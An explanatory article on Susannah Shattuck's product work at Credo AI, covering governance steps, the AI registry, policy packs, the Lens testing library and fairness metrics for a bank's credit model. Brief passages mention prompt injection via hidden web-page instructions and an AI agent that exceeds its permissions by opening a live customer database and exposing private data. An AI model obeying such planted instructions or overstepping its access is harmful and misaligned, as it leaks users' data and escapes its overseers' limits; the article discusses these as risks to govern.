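# Susannah Shattuck and the design of Credo AI's governance platform

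## Who is Susannah Shattuck, and what problem did she think governance software should solve?

Susannah Shattuck is a product manager who works on AI governance, the policies and processes for deciding how to build, buy, use and check an AI system. As Head of Product at Credo AI, which sells governance software, she wrote several of the company's explanations of what governance is and how to start.

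A bank that scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model might want governance software because it has to decide who tests the model for bias, which test results would hold back its launch, and what to tell applicants it turns down. Neither engineers nor lawyers can answer all of these questions alone. On its website, Credo AI describes AI governance from 2020 to 2023 as manual work, done with spreadsheets and ad hoc reviews by teams that worked separately. The company has a commercial interest in that description because it sells software to replace the manual work.

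### From IBM to Credo AI

According to Data Council's conference speaker profile, *Susannah Shattuck*, her interest in governance began on IBM's Watson implementations team, where she saw first-hand how machine-learning projects go wrong. By 2019 she was offering manager (roughly, product manager) for Watson OpenScale, IBM's software for monitoring models in use. In *IBM to snuff out AI bias with updated Watson OpenScale*, the journalist Bobby Hellard quoted her on regulators' growing attention to algorithmic bias.

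The feature she was promoting detected sex, ethnicity, marital status and age in a model and recommended monitoring them for bias. Previously, as she explained in IBM's *Making Monitoring AI Bias a Little Easier*, users had to pick by hand which attributes to monitor. The feature also suggested which groups to compare, such as women and non-binary people against men. Users could change any of these suggestions. This division of labour between software and user returns in her later work.

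After IBM she worked at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects, and at Arthur AI, which makes tools for monitoring machine learning. She then joined Credo AI, which Navrina Singh had founded in March 2020. Singh had previously worked at companies such as Microsoft and Qualcomm (USC Marshall, *Navrina Singh*). In *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh*, Singh (2022) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that she wanted to help organisations deliver "Responsible AI" at scale, meaning systems that are fair, transparent, secure and auditable as well as accurate.

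The exact date Shattuck left Credo AI is unclear. She was still Head of Product in a podcast interview that Audible's *Responsible Ai and Governance with Credo AI* (2024) dates to 10 September 2024. Credo AI (2025) advertised for a Head of Product on 27 October 2025, which suggests that she had left by then. An undated staff directory profile, The Org's *Susannah Shattuck*, lists her current job as Senior Product Manager for AI data and governance at Google.

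### Governance as the rules of a flight

In November 2022 Shattuck published two posts on Credo AI's blog, with her colleagues Ian Eisenberg and Catharina Doria as contributors. Both posts are marketing and end by inviting readers to write to the company's sales address, but they also contain her fullest argument.

Shattuck (2022), in *What Is AI Governance and Why Should You Care?*, starts with the example of a commercial flight. A flight needs an aircraft, whose many parts require regular testing, and people, including pilots, cabin crew, mechanics, air traffic controllers and even the passengers. These people use tools, from torque wrenches to radar, which give them data such as wind speed and altitude. A set of rules connects all of these. In her account, governance is the part that answers questions such as which checks the crew must make before departure and when the plane is ready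 to fly.

The aircraft's counterpart in AI is a system of one or more models, each with its training data. The people include the data scientists who build the system, the managers who decide where to use it, the regulators who limit that use, and those affected by the results. The tools are programs for testing and monitoring. She uses "data" to mean measurements of the system's behaviour, such as its error rates, not the data that trained it. AI governance is then the set of policies and processes that gets these people to use the right tools, collect the right measurements and make better decisions about the system.

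This definition concerns decisions more than models. A company could have excellent bias-testing software and still lack governance in Shattuck's sense if nobody had agreed who reads the results or what result would stop a launch.

Shattuck chose a plane for her comparison because some of its failures can't be undone. An organisation can release a simple system, watch what happens and learn from its mistakes, but nobody can undo a crash. The comparison fits less well than she suggests, because aviation learned many of its rules by investigating crashes. A biased hiring tool also tends to fail without drawing attention, rejecting one applicant at a time, so its failures may be harder to notice than to prevent.

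Shattuck concedes that AI differs from aviation in two ways. First, engineers have decades of knowledge about planes and nothing comparable about AI, so AI governance has to rely less on hard rules and more on oversight that can change with the technology. She calls balancing this adaptability with standard procedure the field's central challenge. Second, everyone agrees what a flight is for, whereas AI systems have no shared goal. The bank wants its credit model to be accurate because bad loans cost money, but US law also requires the bank not to discriminate by race or gender and to explain a refusal. Somebody has to combine these demands before anyone can say whether the model is acceptable.

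She calls the next step "operationalization", which means taking an abstract goal, such as a fair and transparent system, and "defining the measurements and actions that will instantiate it". She expects these measurements and actions to be imperfect, as business targets are, and to need revision.

### The four steps

Shattuck (2022), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI*, divides the work into alignment, assessment, translation and mitigation.

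Alignment turns goals into requirements. AI researchers often use the word for making a model pursue the aims its designers intend, but Shattuck uses it both for fitting a system to an organisation's principles and for getting the people involved to agree. Technical staff, who know what they can measure, meet with legal, business and ethics staff, who know what matters in the setting. Together they draw up a list of requirements based on principles, laws and how the organisation will use the system. Some requirements are technical, such as a minimum level of performance, and others concern process, such as a document that the developers must write at a given stage.

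Assessment produces evidence based on that list. Development teams do most of the measuring, with open-source libraries and commercial testing tools, but Shattuck insists that measurement is only one part of assessment. Someone also has to review the analysis of harms and benefits that the team made at the start of design. Someone must check that users can get the model card, a short document describing a model and its limits. If the system explains its outputs, the assessors should test whether the people it affects understand those explanations.

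The evidence has to be translated because the people who must act on it often can't interpret it. Shattuck's examples are a precision of 0.96 and a demographic parity ratio of 0.82. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. The parity ratio divides one group's selection rate by another's, so a tool that picks 50 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women scores 0.82. A lawyer can follow that arithmetic and still not know whether 0.82 is a problem. Technical, legal, business and ethics staff therefore turn the evidence into governance artifacts for particular audiences: a dashboard of passed and failed requirements for an internal governance team, a plain-language report for a regulator or user, and an independently certified audit report for a legal department.

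Mitigation means acting on this shared picture. Engineers may retrain the model on more balanced data, or on deliberately misleading inputs to make it harder to fool. Other staff may set up ways for users to report errors or for people to challenge decisions that went against them. Shattuck describes the whole sequence as both linear and iterative. It has to repeat because a retrained model needs new tests.

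In the 2022 talk *Building "Responsible AI"*, Shattuck described seven stages of development, from the first idea to monitoring after launch, and placed checks throughout instead of relying on a single review. If a regulation requires explanations, she advised, a team should rule out models that can't provide them before it starts building.

### Why engineers cannot choose the measure alone

Her best example concerns fairness. An organisation may want parity of outcomes from a hiring algorithm, meaning that it selects women and men at similar rates. It would make no sense to require a cancer detector to find breast cancer equally often in both sexes. The detector should be as accurate as possible for each, which Shattuck calls parity of performance.

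The wrong choice could cause serious harm. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have breast cancer, and 10,000 men, of whom one does. A perfect detector flags 100 women and one man. To flag men and women at the same rate, the hospital would have to make the detector miss 99 of the women with cancer or falsely flag 99 healthy men.

Accuracy, at least in its simplest form, is not a safe choice either. A detector that declared everybody healthy would be right about 99 per cent of the women and 99.99 per cent of the men. Those figures are high and almost equal, but the detector is useless. Singh, who had used a similar comparison in her testimony six weeks before Shattuck's post, added that assessors of cancer detection may care most about false negatives, the sick people whom a system calls healthy, because that mistake can kill. For face recognition that unlocks a phone, they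 may care more about false positives, which let a stranger in. Requiring equal false-negative rates would still not rule out the useless detector, which misses every cancer in both groups, so the requirement also needs a minimum standard.

So the choice draws on several kinds of knowledge. A doctor can say how much harm a missed tumour does. A lawyer knows which differences in hiring rates could count as discrimination, although Credo AI (2021) told the US standards agency NIST that companies were struggling to apply existing employment law to machine learning. An engineer knows what can be measured with the available data. In hiring, for example, nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so a team may be unable to calculate error rates for them.

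After choosing a measure, an organisation still has to set a threshold. Shattuck admits that this is difficult even for people with deep expertise, because most uses of AI have no accepted benchmark. She proposes that organisations publish what they measured, why, and what they found, and she expects standards to develop as the results are compared. It seems optimistic to rely on organisations to do this voluntarily. Singh told the subcommittee that many were reluctant to publish results because they did not know how they compared with competitors, and she asked lawmakers to make reporting compulsory.

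### What the software could take over

If people have to make all these choices, what is left for software? Credo AI's answer names two obstacles, in a product description that appears in a catalogue of tools as OECD's *Credo AI Responsible AI Governance Platform*. (The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, neither vets nor endorses the entries.)

One obstacle is the burden on development teams. Running tests to satisfy a compliance department and writing up the results takes time that data scientists would otherwise spend on new models. They come to resent the process, and a governance programme is much less likely to succeed without their cooperation. The other obstacle is the lack of standardisation. When each team assesses its systems in its own way, managers can't compare risk across projects, and governance staff start from scratch with every new application. Credo AI proposes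 to solve both problems with automated reports and with policy packs, which turn rules into standard requirements and report templates.

The argument is plausible, but the catalogue entry doesn't measure the hours that teams lose or save. The company has also strengthened its claim. In 2022 Singh said that the platform "reduces" the burden on technical teams. Two years later, when Credo AI launched connections to development tools such as Amazon SageMaker and business software such as Jira, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the company's claim that it "eliminates" the burden. That seems inconsistent with Shattuck's account of assessment. A connection between two programs can copy a test result into a report, but people still have to think through who might suffer from a system and sit with rejected applicants to find out whether an explanation makes sense.

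A more modest division of work between software and people fits her posts better. Software can record what a team decided and measured, send questions to the people who have to answer them, and put requirements and reports into a common form. It can also suggest a measure, as OpenScale did. People still choose the system's goals, what fairness means in its setting and what score is acceptable. They also decide how much risk to accept. In her 2024 interview, as summarised in The AI with Maribel Lopez's *Responsible Ai and Governance with Credo AI*, Shattuck said that organisations cannot eliminate every risk and that a good strategy lets low-risk uses go ahead.

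This division also eases an apparent conflict between the company's promise of standardisation and its insistence that no single approach suits every system. Two teams can fill in the same form and set different thresholds. But managers who want to compare projects then get less than the sales pitch suggests, because one team's "pass" may mean something quite different from another's.

The human choices aren't neutral either. In its comments to NIST, Credo AI called the selection of evaluation criteria "an incredibly manual and human process" and warned that power within an organisation affects it. A manager with a launch date may outrank the compliance officer who wants a stricter threshold, and the software will record whichever threshold the organisation adopts.

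A record may also name someone who never does the job. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) criticises a later Credo AI framework, by Eisenberg and two co-authors, for specifying what an organisation must do to manage a risk without verifying that the responsible person does it. The paper promotes its own method for checking who really holds authority over a decision. Shattuck is not listed as an author of the Credo AI framework, but the same gap exists between her second and fourth steps, because evidence that a system falls short changes nothing until someone with the power to act reads it.

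Shattuck (2023) reported in *AI Registry* that by July 2023, Credo AI's prospective and existing clients were asking how to begin governing AI and how to find out which AI projects their own companies were running. Credo AI responded with the AI Registry, a central record of those projects.

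## How does the platform decide which rules apply to an AI system?

The platform matches facts about a project with rules that Credo AI or the customer has stored in it. When a bank enters a credit-scoring model in the AI Registry, for example, the software suggests what could go wrong and which policy packs to apply. People at the bank then decide whether the suggestions make sense.

### From intake to requirements

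Shattuck described this process when she announced the registry in July 2023. A team records where and how it plans to use an AI system. The software uses that information to suggest risk scenarios, which are short statements of possible harm, and governance, risk or privacy staff accept or edit them. The software also recommends policy packs to reduce those risks. An "AI custodian", a technical overseer whose role Shattuck saw emerging at some companies, makes sure that teams register their systems.

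Credo AI's help pages, most of which are undated, explain how the platform selects rules. The glossary lists domain, region, industry and type of AI among the default fields for a new use case. The bank might enter credit risk prediction, the EU, finance and traditional machine learning. All four fields affect which policy packs the platform recommends, but only the domain and type affect the risk scenarios.

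The team then answers a questionnaire. The bank can write the questions itself and attach triggers to them. For instance, if the team answers that the model will refuse applicants without a person checking the decision, a trigger might add a lawyer to the review, move the project into a higher risk category and apply a policy pack.

The suggested scenarios come from a library. A typical scenario is that the system may be biased against underrepresented groups. According to Credo AI's release notes, *April 2024* (2024), users can score each scenario's likelihood and impact before and after the bank acts on it. The company later rebuilt the library because its scenarios overlapped. Credo AI now lists 50 scenarios and matches each to at least one of 42 controls, or protective measures. It says the controls cover "the full spectrum of AI risks", but a fixed list can hardly guarantee that. Matching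 a control to a scenario also doesn't show how much the control would reduce the bank's risk.

The accepted risks and policy packs form a governance plan, the list of requirements that the project has to meet. Reviewers may sign off, ask for changes or object. According to Credo AI's *Reviews Documentation*, the most common outcome is permission to go ahead with the agreed plan, and plain approval is mainly for low-risk projects. The software notes any open requests for changes, but whoever makes the final decision can still approve the project.

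The platform's recommendations depend on the team's first answers. If the team describes its credit model as customer analytics, the platform may not recommend the packs for lending, and a team in a hurry to launch has a reason to choose the milder description. The software also can't recommend rules for a system that nobody entered. Shattuck announced a connection to MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning models, so that models built in-house would show up, but it wouldn't reveal an employee pasting customer data into a public chatbot.

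### Why intake starts small

In *What Are AI Use Cases?*, Shattuck (2024) distinguished two kinds of high-risk use case. The first has a large effect on people's lives, livelihoods or access to essential services, as when a credit model helps decide who gets a loan. These uses tend to need legal and regulatory oversight. The second poses a large risk to the business. Her example is a customer support chatbot, which speaks for the brand and needs oversight from managers. Each organisation has to define this second kind for itself, because some tolerate more risk than others. A system can belong to both kinds. For example, a bank's chatbot that wrongly tells a customer she can't defer a payment harms both her and the brand.

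Shattuck believes every use case needs some governance, but the amount should depend on the risk. She recommended starting with a short intake form because engineers and business managers, whose main goal is to get AI into use, may be sceptical of governance. The form takes them little effort. It also lets the governance team send low-risk projects through a light process quickly and separate out the high-risk ones.

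She offered no evidence that sceptics change their minds, but the reasoning is sensible as long as the form includes the right questions. Flagging a harmless project takes up some of the team's time with a review, whereas a dangerous project that passes may hurt someone before anyone looks at it again. A short form should therefore send doubtful cases to the fuller review.

The US government sorts its own AI projects in a similar way. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let federal agencies report twenty common uses, such as sorting email and drafting documents, collectively. Agencies had to report any high-impact use individually and include anything they were unsure whether to report.

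### One model, two sets of requirements

The registry is organised around use cases because the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. *What everyone is getting wrong about AI Governance* (Shattuck, Doria and Aldana, 2024) illustrates this with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. One organisation might use it to help employees search internal documents, while another might build it into an application that helps doctors evaluate patient data and make diagnoses.

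The search tool might mainly need to keep employees from retrieving files they have no right to see and link each answer to its source. A wrong answer from it would usually waste a few minutes, while one from the medical tool could delay treatment. The hospital would need to test the medical tool on cases like its own patients', compare its accuracy across groups, protect medical records and decide how doctors should check its suggestions. It couldn't rely on OpenAI's general test results for GPT-4 for any of this, because they don't describe the hospital's patients or how its doctors work.

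In Credo AI's software, a customer can link a model to a use case and attach policy packs to that use case. *Working with Use Cases* calls the use case the platform's "primary organizational unit". A registry that listed only models would have one entry for GPT-4 and no obvious place to record differences between its uses. OMB also asks agencies to list use cases, which it defines as specific scenarios in which they develop, buy or use AI.

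### Could a company adapt the processes it already has?

Many large organisations already have staff who review privacy, cybersecurity and the reliability of statistical models. Shattuck and her co-authors asked whether such an organisation could adapt one of these review processes to govern AI, and answered no.

They gave several reasons why existing processes aren't enough for AI governance. Privacy reviews follow data, and model risk management looks for technical faults in models, but neither examines the use case. They argued that model risk teams can't set different requirements for the same model in different settings. These teams also often assume full control over a model's design and training, which a customer of GPT-4 doesn't have. Existing lists of risks and laws leave out AI-specific problems, such as a language model inventing facts. AI governance also needs evidence from more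 tools than any existing process connects to.

All three authors worked for Credo AI, and their post ends by recommending its platform. They gave no example of an organisation that had tried to adapt an existing process and failed. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, has since instructed US government agencies to extend existing tools and processes to AI governance whenever possible, to avoid more bureaucracy. That instruction doesn't prove that the older processes work for AI, but it shows that the government, a very large user of AI, rejected the view that they can't be adapted.

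The point about missing content has also weakened, because other software companies can add that content. ServiceNow's *AI Risk and Compliance Content release notes* (2026) list AI laws from California and Colorado among the additions to its general compliance software. DataRobot's *Assess risk* describes a model-building platform that includes a risk page with policy templates for each use case. Credo AI also sells its packs separately from its own platform, and announced in April 2025 that customers of IBM's governance software could buy them as an add-on.

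The post's argument from context is stronger. Somebody has to record what GPT-4 is being used for and set requirements to match, which a review of only the data or only the model will miss. But a hospital could add those questions to its existing privacy review, so the post makes a good case for asking new questions and a much weaker one for buying a new system.

### Inside a policy pack

A policy pack is based on a law, a standard or a company's own policy. According to Credo AI's *Policy Pack Builder Tutorial*, the person building the pack adds a description, an optional effective date, and tags for the domains, industries and regions it covers. The platform uses those tags to recommend the pack for matching use cases.

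The pack's author then adds controls, which are the actions the policy demands. For each control, the author lists requirements and the evidence that would meet them. The evidence may be a measurement with upper and lower limits, a statistical test, a table, an uploaded file, a written answer, a choice from a list, or a yes or no. The author also decides whether the team must provide evidence once for the whole use case or separately for each model in it.

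A pack for the bank's credit model might contain a control on unequal approval rates. Its technical requirement could be a demographic parity ratio of at least 0.8. Its procedural requirements might include a document explaining which groups the team compared and a yes-or-no answer on whether someone outside the team had reviewed the results. The technical requirement is harder to satisfy because the bank has to run a test to get the ratio, while anyone can answer the review question by clicking "yes".

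Because each pack has its own report template, the bank can produce one report on a lending law and another on its internal policy.

The significance of passing a pack depends on where its rules come from. A pack for a law contains Credo AI's interpretation, which doesn't bind regulators or courts. Shattuck's own posts carry a disclaimer that they are not legal advice. A pack for a standard, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, follows guidance that companies mostly adopt by choice. When a company uses a pack for its own policy, it writes the rules and also judges whether it has met them. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a reinsurer that had managed its compliance checks in Excel and worked with Credo AI to turn its internal assessment rules into custom packs.

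### Packs for generative AI

In May 2023 Credo AI extended its packs to generative AI, which produces text, code or images. *Introducing GenAI Guardrails* (Shattuck, 2023) lists the risks that prompted the change. Language models can invent facts, produce abusive text, reveal private data or reproduce copyrighted work. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page that the model reads, causing it to leak data or ignore its own instructions.

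GenAI Guardrails included packs for text, code and image generation. Shattuck divided a generative system into three layers where an organisation could add controls. The infrastructure layer is the computing environment around the model, where controls can keep the model away from sensitive data or stop prompts from leaving the company's network. The model layer is the language model itself. The application layer is the product that people use, where filters can block harmful outputs.

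Shattuck gave examples of controls for the infrastructure and the application but none for the model. This makes sense for a company that uses GPT-4, because it can't retrain the model and has to apply most of its controls to the infrastructure and the application. A bank that built its own credit model could also change the model directly.

Besides checklists, Shattuck said, the release included connections to other tools that let governance staff set up the filters themselves, and a protected space where employees could experiment with language models.

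### Does a registry satisfy "AI inventory" laws?

In her January 2024 post, Shattuck wrote that a registry "will quickly get you in compliance" with new rules requiring an "AI inventory". She named the EU AI Act, guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget, and a recent US executive order. This was wrong for most private companies, because these rules don't require them to inventory all their AI.

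The EU's registration rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 49*, applies mainly to systems that the AI Act lists as high-risk because of their use in areas such as hiring, education and credit. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must register it in an EU database before selling it or putting it into service. Public authorities must also register their own use of such a system. A private bank that buys a credit-scoring tool does not have to register its use, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm.

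To register the tool under the Act, its developer has to supply instructions for use and a formal declaration that the system conforms to the Act. Most of the work is in qualifying for that declaration. An entry in Credo AI's registry is not enough, but an internal registry is useful earlier, when a company is trying to find out which of its systems might be high-risk.

The US rules bind federal agencies. Their duty to report AI use cases began with an executive order at the end of the first Trump administration, and Congress later wrote it into law, according to FedScoop. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 individual entries from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier.

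An agency could well use a registry to manage its entries, but the form covers work that software can't do for it. For a high-impact system already in use, OMB asks whether the agency tested it beforehand, whether it was independently reviewed and whether people can appeal its decisions. Keeping an inventory also doesn't ensure that it is complete or follows the guidance. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 agencies add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance.

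### Keeping a pack up to date

Credo AI launched its EU AI Act Readiness Pack in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, so customers could start early but were preparing for a draft. The pack listed requirements by a use case's risk category and gave each use case a "readiness score". Credo AI gave the maximum fine as €40 million or 7 per cent of annual revenue in its launch announcement, but as 6 per cent on an undated page about its policy packs.

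The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to demonstrate compliance weren't ready.

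Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act's high-risk rules will cover a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Whether the rules apply to the bank's credit model may therefore depend on when it went on the market and what has changed since. Domain, region, industry and type of AI don't contain that information, so besides changing the date in the pack, Credo AI has to collect it through the intake questionnaire.

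From 2 December 2026, the amendment also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator can fall under the ban if such output is foreseeable and its developer hasn't taken adequate precautions, so a pack for image generation has to check those precautions.

Updating a pack too early, while a change is still only a proposal, can be as bad as updating it late. The European Commission proposed dropping registration for systems that their providers judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Legislators kept the requirement in a simpler form, so a company that had deleted it from its pack would have had to restore it. The need for constant updates is probably the best reason to buy a pack instead of writing one, provided that the seller keeps it current.

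### The registry and packs in 2026

Credo AI's 2026 website offers packs for the EU AI Act, NIST's framework, the ISO 42001 standard for managing AI, and security standards such as SOC 2. Its *The Trust Layer for Enterprise AI* also lists packs for OMB's rules and for Colorado's rules on automated decisions. The company still covers New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools.

The registry now includes AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as changing a database or placing an order. Aldana (2025) announced a preview of this feature in September in *The Era of AI Agents Has Arrived*. The registry records what each agent can do, what it can access and how much it may decide on its own. Aldana also announced risk scenarios for agents that exceed their permissions or cause failures in connected systems. By 2026 the company was also offering maps of which agents,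 models, tools and data depend on one another.

Agents make it harder to base requirements on a use case described at intake. Aldana gives the example of a coding agent that opens a live customer database to help fix a bug and exposes private information. Its stated purpose, helping programmers, was accurate but would have suggested little danger. Its access to the database was a better indication of the risk. Giving an agent a new tool after approval may increase its risks without changing its purpose, so the team needs to update the entry and have it reviewed again.

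Credo AI has also begun to automate intake. The company says its AI assistant can suggest metadata for a new use case and fill in questionnaire answers from the team's documents, citing its sources. This saves typing, but an error in a suggested answer could lead the platform to apply the wrong policy packs, and a busy team may not check the citations.

Even the right packs don't necessarily stop a system that breaks their rules. Credo AI's *Measurable Trust for Every AI System* advertises monitoring of agents in use and a way to refer risky actions to a person. It describes enforcement through software release tools and through the gateways that control traffic between programs as "planned".

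## How does the platform check whether an AI system meets its requirements?

The platform compares the requirements in a policy pack with evidence, which means test results and documents about the AI system. Engineers produce some of this evidence by running code on the model and its data. The rest comes from people who write and review documents. In the platform's early years, Credo AI also offered a free tool, Credo AI Lens, for the engineers' part of the work.

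### Checks from idea to monitoring

In her 2022 talk at the Data Council conference, Shattuck set out a schedule for collecting evidence, with checks throughout a project's life.

For a bank's credit model, the schedule would start with a review of whom the model could affect, directly or indirectly, how it could harm them, and which laws apply to the use case. Shattuck advised teams to talk to the people concerned and invite them into the design. While designing the model, the bank would agree on requirements and plan how to measure them. It would then assess the dataset, then the model. Around launch, it would carry out a risk and compliance review and publish model cards and other disclosures. Audits of fairness as well as accuracy would continue for as long as the bank used the model.

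Shattuck wanted teams to test data for fairness and privacy problems before they tested models. Suppose the bank removes race from its data but keeps postcodes, which can indicate race in a segregated city. If the bank finds this proxy before training, it can drop or change one column instead of having to retrain the model and repeat the tests later. It still has to test the model, because even when the data contains no proxies, a model can make more mistakes about a group with few examples.

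The same reasoning supports her advice that, before building starts, teams rule out models whose outputs can't be explained as required. She also suggested putting fairness measures into the objective function, the quantity that training optimizes. A team that does this should also test with other measures, since training may improve the chosen measure without making the model fairer in other ways.

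### How Lens worked

Credo AI released Lens, a free, open-source Python package, alongside its platform in April 2022 (AIwire, 2022). In a talk that year, Ian Eisenberg, then Credo AI's head of data science, said Lens was needed because developers often didn't know about the good open-source tests that already existed or couldn't easily fit them into their work (Eisenberg, 2023, in *Credo AI DS head on operationalizing responsible AI*).

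*Credo AI Lens™* (Puletti, 2023), to which Eisenberg and Catharina Doria contributed, gives the clearest account of how to use Lens. Puletti's example is a model that predicts which borrowers will default.

1. The data scientist wraps the trained model and a set of test data in Lens objects, which put them into a form that Lens can read. The test data includes a sensitive feature, such as sex or age, so that Lens can compare groups.
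2. They create a Lens object to run the tests.
3. They add evaluators, the components that each carry out one kind of assessment. Puletti adds one for performance and one for fairness, and names the measures he wants.
4. They run Lens and, if the bank uses Credo AI's platform, export the results to it.

An evaluator is what programmers call an adapter, which lets pieces of code with incompatible inputs and outputs work together. Credo AI built Lens this way because assessment methods were changing quickly and other people had already written many of the tests. In his version of Shattuck's slides, Eisenberg listed fairness and security tools from IBM, Microsoft and Google among those available. With an adapter for each tool, a bank could use several without rewriting its code every time. However, an adapter can't correct a fault in the tool it wraps. Puletti also acknowledged that the selection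 represented Credo AI's view of which tests were most useful.

By January 2023 Lens officially supported five kinds of assessment:

- Equity: whether outcomes differ between groups.
- Fairness: whether the model performs differently for different groups, and whether other data acts as a proxy for a sensitive feature.
- Performance: how well the model does on measures the user picks, overall and for each group.
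- Explainability: which inputs matter most to the model.
- Data profiling: a statistical description of the dataset.

Shattuck's 2022 slides also included tests of language models for toxicity, profanity and verbosity. Puletti's official list didn't include those, or any test of privacy or security, although the same post named privacy and security among the things Lens made easy to assess. Lens's experimental features may have covered some of what the list left out.

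The explainability test used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input, such as income, contributed to a prediction. SHAP works on many types of model, but it may not remove the need for Shattuck's warning about models nobody can explain. The researchers Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon found SHAP or a similar method, LIME, in six of 18 AI tools that national governments used, according to IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*. They objected that people typically use these methods to explain a single decision. That suits a refused applicant, but an auditor needs to know how the model behaves in general.

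### A credit model that passes and fails

Puletti's example measures precision, recall and equal opportunity but gives no results, so the numbers below are invented. They describe a test on 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each of two groups. "Flagged" means the model predicted a default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who defaulted | 100 | 100 |
| Defaulters the model flagged | 80 | 70 |
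| Borrowers who repaid | 900 | 900 |
| Repayers the model flagged | 20 | 30 |

The model flagged 200 people and was right about 150, so its precision is 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75.

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of defaulters the model caught. It is 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 for group A and 70 ÷ 100 = 0.70 for group B. Equal opportunity compares these two rates, and the gap is 0.10. If the bank's policy pack allows a gap of at most 0.05, the model fails.

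But the model flagged exactly 100 people in each group. If the bank refused everyone the model flagged, both groups would have the same approval rate, and the model would pass a test of demographic parity. Eisenberg said that each such measure is only one way of making fairness measurable.

The result also depends on which outcome the code treats as "positive", which in this model is defaulting on the loan. If the data scientist had chosen repayment instead, the true positive rate would be the share of good borrowers whom the model cleared: 880 of 900 in group A and 870 of 900 in group B. The gap would be about 0.01, and the same model would pass the same limit. Yet the people with the strongest complaint are those who would have repaid but didn't get a loan, and there are 30 of them in group B compared with 20 in group A. A policy pack that requires only "equal opportunity" within 0.05 leaves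 the choice of positive outcome to whoever writes the code.

A pack can also contain requirements that conflict. Dalhousie University's *Algorithmic bias & fairness frames* explains that if the two groups defaulted at different rates, no useful model could give them equal approval rates, equal error rates and equal precision all at once. Whoever writes the pack would have to choose among these requirements or allow some inequality in each.

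### From policy pack to report

According to Puletti, Lens reads the list of required assessments from a policy pack, runs them and exports the results to the platform, which tracks them and turns them into reports. A second Python library, Connect, transfers information between Lens and the platform. Credo AI moved this task out of Lens in version 1.1.3, according to its *Releases*.

The bank's data scientist first registers an assessment plan, the list of evidence that a policy pack requires for a use case. Connect can download the plan, or read it from a file if the computer has no internet connection. Each requirement in the plan may have tags. In an example from Credo AI's *connect.governance.governance.Governance*, one requirement applies to every model, another only to models tagged as high-risk, and another only to high-risk models with two possible outcomes. If someone tags the credit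 model as low-risk, only the general requirement remains, so a mistaken tag could remove the most important tests.

Connect then converts each result into a standard record. For the gap above, the record would contain the name of the measure, the value 0.10 and a label for the source, such as the version of Lens that produced it. The record can also include a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the sample, but Credo AI's *connect.evidence.evidence.MetricEvidence* makes this optional. With only 100 defaulters in each group, a rough 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from −0.02 to 0.22, so the true gap might be zero or more than four times the limit. Without the interval, readers could not tell from the value 0.10 whether it came from this small sample or from a million borrowers.

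When the data scientist exports the records, Connect checks them against the plan and reports what is missing. The documentation describes this as a completeness check, so a complete set of evidence may still contain a failing score. The acceptable limits are in the policy pack.

By default, Lens left the bank's model and data on the bank's own computers. This protected borrowers' privacy, but Credo AI couldn't recalculate the figure it received. Connect also accepts results from other code. In the introductory demonstration, Credo AI trains a model on made-up data, calculates two scores without Lens and sends them to the platform. This is useful to a bank with its own tests, but someone outside the team has to rerun those tests before anyone can rely on the figures for an important decision.

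### What 0.96 and 0.82 leave out

Suppose the bank improves its model, which then has a precision of 0.96 and a demographic parity ratio of 0.82. Shattuck used these two scores to show why raw results need translating.

The precision of 0.96 can look excellent to a manager even if the model misses most defaulters. If 100 borrowers were going to default, the model could reach 0.96 by flagging only 25 people, 24 of them correctly, and missing the other 76. The manager needs to know what those 76 loans would cost and whether the bank's present method does any better.

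The ratio of 0.82 would pass a policy pack with a minimum of 0.8. This threshold comes from US hiring guidance, where it is called the four-fifths rule. One of the two researchers who criticised the use of SHAP told IAPP that the rule was spreading around the world as an easy automated test, despite legal and technical criticism. The bank's lawyer needs to know which groups the team compared, how many applicants were in each, and whether the bank can justify the difference under lending law.

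A regulator may know nothing about the bank's model, so the plain-language report Shattuck suggested would be of little use unless it also explained the bank's tests, their results and what the bank did about any failures.

Credo AI added templates for such reports in November 2022. Announcing them in *Credo AI Product Update*, Shattuck (2022) wrote that a simple compliance report had taken some customers' data science teams weeks or even months. She didn't say how long it took with the templates. A template can save work by defining the ratio and printing it beside the limit, but the lawyer still has to provide the legal justification.

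Translating test results can also remove too much detail. AIwire reported that at launch the platform turned Lens results into risk scores for areas such as fairness and performance. The credit model in the table had perfectly equal approval rates but an unacceptable gap in true positive rates. A single fairness score would hide the conflict between those two results, which the bank most needs to discuss.

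### Evidence from people

Much of the evidence isn't numerical. To show that it explains refusals properly, the bank might upload its standard letter and notes from interviews with rejected applicants. Someone then has to read them and judge whether they are good enough. To support this work, the November 2022 release included reviews, approvals and attestations, which are formal statements that a report is true. The platform keeps a log of them for internal audits. Shattuck wrote that these features make it easy to ensure that every report is accurate. That is an overstatement, because they record who vouched for a report but not how carefully that person read it.

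### What happened to Lens

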